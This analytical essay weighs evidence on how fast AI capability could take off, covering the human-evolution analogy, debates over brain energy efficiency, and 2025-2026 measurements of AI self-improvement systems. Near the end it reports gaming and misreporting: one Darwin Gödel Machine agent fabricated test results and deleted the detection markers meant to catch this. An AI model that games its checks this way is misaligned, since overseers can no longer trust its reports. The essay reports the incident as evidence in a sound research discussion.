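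Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that animals do pass on what they learn. Many young animals imitate their parents, and in some areas of a monkey's brain about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. If being able to pass on learning were enough to produce a civilisation, every species that learns from its parents should have built one.

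Pope's figures strengthen this objection. By his method, even if chimpanzees pass on only one part in ten million of what they learn, their culture should still advance 120 times faster than their genes. Pope replied that the channels through which animals pass on learning are saturated, meaning that each generation gets roughly the same head start from its parents as the one before.

Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose each generation keeps a share r of the knowledge it inherits and adds a fixed amount c of its own. The total then levels off at

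c / (1 − r)

The ceiling is 10c when r is 90%, 20c when it is 95%, and 100c when it is 99%. A small improvement in copying raises the ceiling a great deal, a result Ngo takes from experiments by Lewis and Laland. If knowledge also helps people make discoveries, each generation adds a further g for every unit it inherits. Culture then still levels off if r + g is below 1, but grows without limit if it is above 1.

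Gradual improvement in brains could be enough to carry a species across that line. This version of Pope's account explains why other animals did not make the same gains, but it brings back the kind of threshold Yudkowsky suspected. Crossing the line produces a hard takeoff only if r + g is well above 1 or the generations are very short. If r + g is 1.01, knowledge doubles every 70 generations, which is about 1,400 years for humans and 17 years for AIs with a new generation every three months.

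The ability to pass on knowledge may not be the only limit. Another commenter guessed that if meerkats could pass on all their knowledge perfectly, they would be perhaps 30% better at living like meerkats. If so, brains had to improve before there was much worth passing on.

Kulveit objects more broadly that nobody knows what set humans apart. Culture probably matters, but so might competition to outwit other humans, life in larger groups, or selection for friendlier temperaments. Fire, which let people spend less energy on digestion, may also have contributed. Culture may also have needed a particular discovery, much as a computer with plenty of memory does nothing interesting until someone writes the right short program. Each possibility has a different counterpart in AI, and several make sudden gains more likely.

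This uncertainty affects a dispute over whether the human leap is evidence for sudden gains in AI. In his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it must be, because everyone would have counted steady growth in human abilities over millions of years as evidence against such gains. Pope answers that his mechanism made a human leap nearly certain whether or not minds in general tend to leap, so the leap is almost no evidence either way.

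Both can be mostly right. Suppose that a general tendency to leap would have made the human leap certain, and that without one, Pope's mechanism still made it 95% likely. Seeing the leap then multiplies the odds of a general tendency by only 1.05, although seeing no leap would have ruled it out. This assumes that Pope's mechanism is correct. If there is a 50% chance that it is wrong, and a leap would then have been only 10% likely without the general tendency, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.9, which is still weak evidence for sudden gains.

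### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope has described only part of what humans do. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he says that open-ended progress requires producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further on those. Pope's account of culture covers the first, which language models also do well because they absorb so much of what people have written. Byrnes thinks the large gains come from having all three.

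Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. People built most of mathematics this way, before computers could check proofs. Human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, yet human knowledge is still growing, so he doubts that humans' leap past other apes was a single release of stored-up learning. If he is right, AI could make a similar transition when it learns to judge and accumulate ideas in any field.

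In January 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available AIs could not yet do this to any significant degree. He noted that AI could already improve at mathematics without a teacher, because software can check every step of a proof. But his argument is mainly about fields like economics and military strategy, which have no comparable way to check answers.

To show how sudden such a transition could be, Byrnes points to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and became superhuman within days. A critic in the comments on Pope's essay accepted that an AI would produce an extreme takeoff if it suddenly learned as efficiently as a human and had a far larger memory and a lifespan of hundreds of thousands of years. But he saw no reason to expect that improvement to arrive all at once, because developers already have weak versions of such learning and keep improving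 them. Byrnes expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run, taking perhaps a couple of years, which is only a little slower than a hard takeoff.

Pope allows that AIs could cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research or by collecting new data that make them more capable. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would release as large an overhang. Byrnes objects that capability also depends on how well a learner uses data. Some scientists learn far more than others from each experiment, and an AI with good judgement might learn a great deal from papers already published.

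One overhang may be growing, however. An AI can now reason at length about a hard problem, but much of what it works out is lost when the session ends. Pope's argument assumes that training uses far more computing power than this temporary learning. If AIs in use consumed a hundred times as much computing power as training did, keeping what they learned might bring a large gain, though far less than the hundred-thousandfold gain he estimates for humans. Developers can already train a model on its own earlier reasoning, which evolution could never do with an animal's thoughts, so they would probably use up this overhang gradually.

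### What the animal evidence favours

Experiments since 2024 have made it hard to argue that only humans build on one another's discoveries. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box that none of them opened in three months. After the researchers trained a few animals to open it, 14 others learned how. Bridges and colleagues (2024) found something similar with a two-step box in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. In both cases humans trained the first animals to succeed, so the experiments show that animals can learn skills from others that they could not invent themselves, but not that they would accumulate such skills in the wild.

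These results support Kulveit's objection to the simplest version of Pope's story, in which animal learning dies with the animal, but they are compatible with saturation. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman argue that animal traditions accumulate but soon stop, and that human culture differs in having no obvious stopping point. This corresponds to r + g being below 1 for other animals and above 1 for humans.

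Wallace's idea that humans have a single ability other apes lack has less support. *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos* (Berthet et al., 2025) reports that bonobos combine calls into phrases whose meaning depends on the parts. This is far from human language, but it suggests that our ancestors extended an ability they already had in a simple form. Young children also perform about as well as young chimpanzees on many tests of reasoning, and far better on tests that they can solve by imitating someone. If a threshold in individual reasoning explained the human advantage, children should do better on the reasoning tests too, unless the advantage appears only later in childhood.

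Genetic evidence gives Yudkowsky some support. Neurons in the human cortex form more connections than those of other apes, and researchers have traced part of the difference to a single gene. Mice given the human version learn some tasks better. Small changes to a brain can therefore have measurable effects, but the mice improved only slightly, and within the range of ordinary mouse abilities.

The timing also favours a cultural explanation. Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools over 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, the tools were about as complex as those people can make without instruction. Complexity then rose quickly, well before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Brains were growing in the same period, so it is unclear from the tools whether better brains or richer culture came first, and each may have driven the other.

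The best-supported explanation is therefore that brains improved gradually until culture could keep growing, and culture then produced most of the human lead over other apes. Christiano's point that selection was not optimizing for culture helps explain why the first stage took so long, and Pope's point helps explain why progress was so much faster afterwards. A repeat of the original human leap is unlikely for AI, because language models start with most of human culture in their training data. But AIs could still begin to add to that culture faster than people can, as Byrnes describes. The speed would then depend on how much each generation of AI adds and how long a generation takes, neither of which can be estimated from the history of apes.

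## How much room an efficient brain leaves for faster gains

Some critics of hard takeoff think neurons are already close to the best physics allows. If so, an AI might have to improve without much better hardware, as human culture did.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on deep learning and graphics chips, makes a detailed case for this in *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain used a million times more energy than it had to, he reasons, chips could keep improving about a millionfold after they matched it. That would take roughly two decades at the usual pace, but an intelligence explosion might make it much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, chips that match it will have little room left to improve, and takeoff will be slower.

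### The brain's energy budget

The limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information always gives off heat. A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the sum, for example, has erased about 8 bits. The minimum heat for each bit is

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

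The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. But signals cross its synapses, the junctions between neurons, only some 10^14 to 10^15 times a second, so each crossing uses enough energy to erase between 7 million and 70 million bits. Yudkowsky considers neurons so wasteful because of comparisons like this. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he blames the thousands of ions that a neuron has to pump back across its membrane after each signal.

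Cannell accounts for most of the gap by arguing that a synaptic event has to use far more energy than one erasure. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), and a switch that used so little would fail almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it would still fail about once in a hundred tries, and Cannell takes 1 eV as the energy needed for a highly reliable bit.

A synapse also multiplies the incoming signal by its own strength, which is more than a simple switch does. Cannell thinks the more precise synapses do this to about 8 bits. Synapses represent quantities by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. Because that number fluctuates at random, 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles and roughly 10,000 eV of energy.

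Then there is the wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses up to 1 eV to pass on a bit. The brain has about a million kilometres of fibres, and at 10 bits a second they would use about 1 watt. With his figures of 10 watts for the whole brain and 10^14 synaptic events a second, the costs compare as follows:

| | Electronvolts per synaptic event |
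|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum for one bit | 0.02 |
| One highly reliable bit | 1 |
| 8-bit multiplication using charged particles | 10,000 |
| Wiring | 60,000 |
| What the brain spends | 600,000 |

For each operation, the brain uses about 30 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but only about nine times Cannell's minimum for multiplication and wiring together. He estimates that the graphics processing units (GPUs) used for AI are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits, so they don't have room for a millionfold improvement either.

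Cannell gives a similar reason for neurons being so much slower than chips. A machine as efficient as the brain would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster, and a head couldn't get rid of that much heat.

### Disputes about the physics

DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes all three energy requirements. Storing a bit reliably does take more than Landauer's minimum energy, but a suitable device could recover most of it when erasing the bit, so only the minimum has to turn into heat. Multiplication doesn't require counting charged particles, and a digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using 0.32 eV. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

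Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which, like brains, lose all the energy they use to represent a bit. He said almost nobody was working on reversible computers, which recover this energy. He accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". This is a large concession, because his limit holds only until someone builds a different kind of machine, while a true thermodynamic limit would apply to any future design. Cannell's limit would still matter in a takeoff lasting months, since replacing the world's chips with an untried kind would probably take years.

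The wiring estimate drew the most criticism. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, gives a different explanation for the energy that chips lose in their wires. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a signal down a wire. Engineers use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose roughly 500,000 times more energy than they need to. Tiny voltage converters, or switches that work at a lower voltage, would avoid this. Byrnes thinks both are possible in principle but very hard to manufacture, and he doesn't expect them soon. He also doubts that the question matters much for the risk from AI.

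One critic also offered a counterexample to Cannell's wire model, calculating that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry data while losing about 0.05 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre. Cannell's figure was about 10 femtojoules, 200 times as much. Cannell replied that his figure applied to wires packed together at the nanometre scale, and that he regretted calling it fundamental.

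The calculation appears in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), which closed a contest Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had set up to check Cannell's claims. Gietelink Oldenziel had liked the argument enough to give a talk on it, but the debate left him "much more skeptical", and he thought the wire model was probably invalid. He calls himself a layman, so the cable calculation is better evidence than his change of mind. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

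Cannell's argument about heat has separate problems. He uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature at which an object radiates heat as fast as it produces it. For 10 watts spread over 0.01 square metres, he gets a temperature high enough to boil blood. A brain a tenth as wide would reach about 900 °C. Several commenters on *Brain Efficiency* objected that brains and chips lose little heat by radiation. Blood or a metal heat sink carries the heat away by contact and can release it over a much larger surface elsewhere.

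One critic also argued that a smaller computer might get no hotter. If it were half as wide, its wires would be half as long and use half the power. Each square centimetre of surface would have to shed twice as much heat, but the heat would have half as far to travel, so the temperature would stay the same. The critic was not confident that the last step would work in practice. Cannell answered that shortening the wires doesn't reduce the energy that synapses use, so cooling would still get harder. He said he had used the radiation formula only to show how hot a brain would get without active cooling, and that his main conclusion didn't depend on it.

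The calculation seems wrong even for that purpose. A sphere with the brain's volume has a surface area of about 0.05 square metres, five times the area Cannell uses. With the larger area, his formula gives an equilibrium temperature of about −27 °C.

### Limits that chips don't share

Even if all of Cannell's figures were correct, they would show only that the brain is efficient for an organ that runs on food, grows from common materials and fits inside a skull. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared the brain to a bird, which flies a long way on few calories. An airliner burns far more energy, but jet fuel is cheap and passengers care about speed and price.

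AI developers can buy energy too. Cannell estimates that a human-level AI on 2021 GPUs would need about a kilowatt per copy, a hundred times what the brain uses. He estimates that power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year, far less than a researcher's salary. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* said that a superintelligence could just build "a brain the size of a factory".

Cannell replied that energy would become a larger share of the cost as chips approached their limits, and that designs resembling the brain would then win on price. He added that energy limits the number of copies. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he put the world's power production at under 5 terawatts, enough for 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. That is still far more than the number of scientists alive. He expects the supply of chips to run out long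 before the supply of energy, and a shortage of chips doesn't depend on how efficient neurons are.

Another commenter asked whether the same argument would show that animals are close to optimal. It probably would, because a chimpanzee's neurons work much like a human's. If efficient tissue left no room for sudden gains, humans could not have become so much more intelligent than other apes with similar tissue. Cannell attributes the human lead to a larger primate brain and to language, which let people learn from one another. He also argues that such a transition happens only once, which may be true but isn't supported by the physics of neurons.

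### Better algorithms and the time to retrain

Defenders of hard takeoff mostly expect it to come from an AI running better software on existing computers. Such an AI would need to do more with each operation, but would not need to reduce the energy each operation uses.

Cannell's main answer, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), is that there is probably no dramatically better method of producing intelligence left to find. His evidence is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years exploring circuits for intelligence and found similar solutions in distant lineages, and that AI researchers then arrived at neural networks as well. He admits that this argument about software is "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware, but points out that he correctly predicted the success of large neural networks.

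The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two searches had been independent. Cannell himself describes deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain, so the similar results aren't surprising. Both designs could still be far from the best possible one.

The efficiency of the brain's software is also hard to measure. Cannell compares the brain with the computing power needed to run a neural network of the same size. But a commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* noted that the computing power needed to simulate a brain doesn't show how much computation its tasks need. A pocket calculator can do long multiplication, but simulating a person doing it would take an enormous computer. Cannell accepts that brains are bad at arithmetic, and says his claim is about tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision.

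His strongest argument about software concerns the time it takes to train each new model. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10^26 operations a day. He thought that training a human-level AI would take between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and that each further step in capability might take ten times as many as the last. If an AI somehow controlled every one of those GPUs, the steps would take roughly this long:

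| Step above human level | If human level takes 10^24 operations | If human level takes 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 hours | 12 days |
| Second | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| Third | 12 days | 3 years |
| Fourth | 4 months | 32 years |

Cannell thinks this scenario is unlikely. He guesses that only about a tenth of the GPUs could be rented at any time, and that renting them all would cost around $20 million a day. Unless training works well when spread across the world, the usable computing power would be 10 to 100 times smaller, and each step would take 10 to 100 times longer.

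But the foom Cannell argues against is a rise within hours or days. A hard takeoff can last for months, and the lower training estimate allows three steps in about two weeks and a fourth within another four months. The stock of chips has also grown greatly since 2023. Ten times as much computing power would divide every time in the table by ten, though Cannell adds that people with better AI would then be harder to outpace.

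More importantly, the table assumes that software doesn't improve. If a better algorithm reached each new step with the same computing power as the last, every step would take as long as the first. Defenders of hard takeoff have this kind of gain in mind, so the table isn't evidence against it. The minimum time for each training run would still be a limit.

Another reader expected AI researchers to avoid most large training runs by adjusting and combining existing models. Cannell agreed with much of this but thought large training runs would stay important, because current models gain most of their lasting knowledge from them. A third reader predicted that software would bring a roughly hundredfold gain over six to twelve months before slower hardware changes became necessary. Both readers considered this a relatively slow takeoff, though it is close to the boundary of a hard one. Cannell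 lists several developments that would make him expect a faster takeoff, including evidence that brain-level performance needs little computing power and breakthroughs in training models across scattered computers.

### What spare computing power would add

Suppose instead that the medium is already well optimised, and that far more of it is available than the first human-level AI needs. By Cannell's own figures, this hardware overhang could be large. He estimates that a single GPU from 2021 performs about as many operations as a brain, although it has less than a thousandth of the memory. A thousand GPUs could therefore hold one brain-sized model and run about a thousand copies of it. By this measure, the GPUs Nvidia produced in 2021 equalled about five million brains.

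This is partly because he assumes that each synaptic event uses a lot of energy. 10 watts therefore can't power very many of them, and a computer doesn't need to be extraordinarily powerful to keep up. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes similarly treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what human-level AI requires.

Cannell thinks the missing ingredient is knowledge. If developers knew the brain's remaining secrets, he says, they could train a brain-sized model in about a month for about $1 million. An efficient brain therefore leaves little room for better chips but may still allow a large, sudden gain from existing ones. How sudden the gain is depends on how quickly the knowledge arrives. Cannell expects it to come gradually, whereas Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a far more compute-efficient kind of AI to emerge suddenly. That AI could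 then use spare computing power to run faster, make more copies of itself, grow larger or improve its algorithms.

Evolution could not make neurons much faster, because of how they signal and the heat they would give off. A machine could avoid both limits. If it matched the brain's efficiency and drew 10 kilowatts, it could do a year of human thinking in about nine hours, but no such machine exists yet. On a GPU, a large model spends much of its time and energy fetching its connections from memory, so Cannell thinks a thousand copies at human speed will be feasible much sooner than one copy at a thousand times human speed.

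Natural selection has never been able to copy a trained brain, but copying a trained AI takes only the hardware to run the copy. With enough idle chips, a research workforce could grow from one AI to a million almost as fast as the chips could load the model. The growth would then stop until someone built more chips. The copies would share the same blind spots, which is why Cannell expects digital minds to be less diverse than people.

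Evolution did make brains larger, but slowly, and within limits set by food, birth and the time an animal takes to mature. Comparisons between species suggest that size alone is not enough for human-level intelligence. An elephant has about 250 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a human, though few of them are in the neocortex, the outer layer that does much of the brain's complex processing. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with about 20 billion in humans.

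Cannell thinks a larger brain is useful only if it gets more experience to learn from, and he notes that the animals with the largest brains live for 40 years or more. An AI could get that experience by pooling what many copies learn, but a larger AI would usually need more training, so gains in size would come no faster than training runs. One critic asked why scaling up an ape's brain should have brought language if scaling up further would bring nothing comparable. Cannell expects larger minds to gain new skills and knowledge, but not another change as profound as language. The evolutionary record doesn't settle this, because no animal has combined human language with a brain much larger than a human's.

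Evolution could improve the brain's algorithms, but only with ones that suited slow neurons working in parallel. A person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, which gives neurons time for only about a dozen steps in a row. An algorithm that needed a thousand steps in a row would be too slow to be useful to an animal, even if it took less computation in total.

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* illustrated this with the sine function. A program with only two clock cycles to find a sine must look it up in an enormous table, but with two hundred cycles it can calculate the answer using almost no memory. Cannell replied that working through steps one at a time leaves most of a chip idle, and that fetching data from distant memory wastes energy. This is a good argument against an AI that works only in sequence, but an AI could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast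 sequential one.

Differences between people are also evidence of how much algorithms matter. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* pointed out that Einstein was far more productive in science than an average person without using more computing power, and asked why an AI could not go further still. Cannell answered that human ability seems to level off. About 100 billion people have lived, and he sees no sign that any was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. But all those people had brains of about the same size, built from the same gene pool and trained for one lifetime, so the levelling off may reflect limits that an AI would not share.

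## What AI systems have shown about self-improvement

AI systems now help build better AI systems, so measurements can replace some of the analogies. These measurements provide evidence about whether progress depends on rare breakthroughs and whether it speeds up as AI does more of the work.

### Where past gains came from

Researchers have estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which innovations produced this gain. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much extra computation the models without them needed to do equally well. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. From other studies, they estimated that the ones they hadn't tested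 added less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than a hundredfold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest by training models at several scales. Most innovations saved about the same proportion of computation at every scale. The exception was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. After six such increases, it is 128 times as efficient. Including effects like this, they could explain a factor of 6,930, most of it due to the transformer.

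The transformer was arguably a breakthrough that nobody could have scheduled. It did not cause a sudden jump in 2017, because its advantage grew over several years as developers spent more on computing. One rare discovery can therefore lead to a long stretch of smooth progress without the need for further miracles.

This result weakens the case for a takeoff on a fixed stock of computers. A 22,000-fold gain in eleven years means efficiency doubled every nine months, while a hundredfold gain over the same period means it doubled only every twenty months. The slower rate may be the better guide if an AI could improve its software but not enlarge its training runs. In that case, estimates that each doubling of research effort brings more than one doubling of efficiency could be too high, because they come from years when computing power was also growing.

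The period Gundlach studied ends before the next large change. In late 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for an acceleration around that time and found one on three of four measures of capability. Those three draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Both subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results, because a computer can check the answers. On the fourth measure, where models have no external tools, Epoch found no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

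Progress in AI has combined a few large changes with a lot of ordinary work. The transformer arrived about seven years before reasoning models. If a takeoff needed several more discoveries of that size, AI would have to find them far faster than people have.

### How quickly AI's tasks are getting longer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can do. It estimates how long each task takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

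METR originally estimated that AI systems' time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. The actual horizon was almost four times that, so the old trend was not a ceiling on progress.

The faster rate is not new, however. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave these doubling times for its old set of tasks and a revised one:

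| Period | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is nearly the same as the figure from the old tasks for the period since 2024, and slower than the figure from the revised tasks. The measurements fit a single shift to a steeper exponential trend better than they fit continuing acceleration. Wallace said that sustained, faster-than-exponential improvement would refute his rule, and a single change of rate isn't enough for that.

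Self-improvement is also unlikely to have caused the change, because the change began when AI was still doing very little AI research by itself. The new way of training reasoning models is a more obvious explanation.

These comparisons are rough because the tasks keep changing. In January METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The November set contained even harder tasks. The rate also depends on which models and months the calculation includes. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months, for example, is a doubling every 4.2 months.

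Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how noisy the estimates can be. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, METR had already put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. She concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and November's figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast. Taken literally, the estimates mean that the horizon more than doubled in under three months and then took most of a year to double again, but noise alone could produce both the fast growth and the slowdown.

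Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's revised estimate of the time horizon for the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, is 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then may reflect models passing through this easier range. That would not explain the growth above one hour.

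Developers also spent far more money. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) puts annual spending on AI research and development at $52 billion in 2020 and a projected $250 billion in 2025. Exponential growth in spending and computing power can sustain exponential growth in ability without any feedback from AI. To detect feedback, researchers have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of this added spending, which they can't do from time horizons alone.

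Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test of simple game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, although people could solve all of it. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

A rise like this can look like a leap even when the underlying progress is steady. Going from 1% to 70.3% raises the odds of success from 1 in 99 to about 2.4 to 1, which is nearly eight doublings in eight months. If the odds had doubled every month from 1%, the score would have been only 14% after four months, with most of the rise still to come. Developers could also target this kind of task once they had seen it. Still, eight months from failure to a high score is fast, and it weakens the expectation that each newly found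 gap in AI's abilities will take years to close.

AI agents do less well at real research than on tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This suggests a 50% horizon for such work of around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the longest METR found. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

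Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, argues that the gap is also widening. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, his reconstruction of the trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times his central estimate of 12 minutes for OpenAI. Part of this difference comes from the projection, because METR later measured at most 27 hours at 50% success, and a horizon at 80% is always shorter. Naam acknowledges the objection that some tasks in the company records may be impossible. Still, if he is right that ability in real work is growing more slowly than test scores, a takeoff would need more than a continuation of METR's trend.

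AI models have done poorly on METR's harder-to-score tasks. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations for AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research direction takes similar judgement, and Byrnes expects the largest gains to come when AI acquires it.

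### Programs that improve programs

Several systems already search for better code much as evolution searches for better organisms. Google DeepMind announced one of them, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. A user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the best versions so far, and the model proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores each new version and keeps the promising ones to build on in later rounds. The language model can change several lines together, so it can make improvements that need two changes at once, which natural selection finds slowly.

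DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. On most problems it did no better than people already had, though in some of those cases there may have been nothing better to find.

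AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It made one training step 23% faster for Gemini, the language model it uses, which shortened the whole training process by 1%.

This is a feedback loop, but a very weak one. If every round cut training time by 1%, halving the time would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at one round every three months. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said that each round took months. Ord thinks this delay matters a great deal.

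The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI also introduced in May 2025, works on its own code. It begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the program that gives the model tools and instructions. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
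2. The parent's records of failed tasks go to a language model, which suggests an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own program to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a sample from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round. Many of the improvements were unremarkable, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

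The researchers also switched off parts of the system. When the original agent made every change, instead of improved agents making them, the score reached 39%. When the system kept only the latest agent rather than an archive, the score reached 23%. So agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents, but being able to return to earlier versions mattered more. This resembles natural selection, where a population that keeps many variants is less likely to get stuck.

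All these gains came from changes to the program around the language model, not to the model itself. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which solved about 73% of SWE-bench with fairly simple code around it. A new model from human developers thus achieved more than the program had in two weeks of modifying itself.

### Why the loops level off

El Louadi, a professor of management in Tunis, wrote in late November 2025 that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had shown modest gains over one or two cycles and then a plateau. The Darwin Gödel Machine had already contradicted this by continuing to find better agents over dozens of rounds. El Louadi's main example is OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose gains he says level off after two to four extra steps of reasoning. But longer reasoning about one problem doesn't change the model, so it is a poor test of self-improvement.

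The evidence for the claim is stronger for systems that judge their own work. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews many such experiments. In Self-Refine, for instance, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, but the gains stop after a few rounds. Models without an outside check on their reasoning often make their answers worse. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can also cause "model collapse", in which successive models gradually lose the variety of the original data.

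Self-improvement loops with a reliable outside test last longer, but only as long as the test is informative. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on benchmarks and scoring rules that people designed. When the researchers asked it to stop an agent from inventing the results of tests it had never run, one version cheated by deleting the markers they were using to detect the problem. Retries don't help if the system counts such a result as a success.

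El Louadi also cites spending as evidence of diminishing returns. As annual spending grew almost fivefold, the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence, because scores must rise more slowly as they approach the maximum of 100%. His observation that people conceived every major architectural advance between 2023 and 2025 is stronger evidence, because a program that tunes an existing design may never arrive at the next one.

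A system can also keep getting better at its tasks without getting any better at improving itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write each round as

X(k+1) = I(k) applied to X(k), given the feedback F(k)

Here X(k) is whatever the system is improving in round k, and I(k) is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes and decides which to keep. If the improver stays the same in every round, the process is repeated optimisation, however good X becomes. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver to get better too. One way to test for this is to give an early improver and a later one the same starting agent and the same resources, and compare how much each improves the agent.

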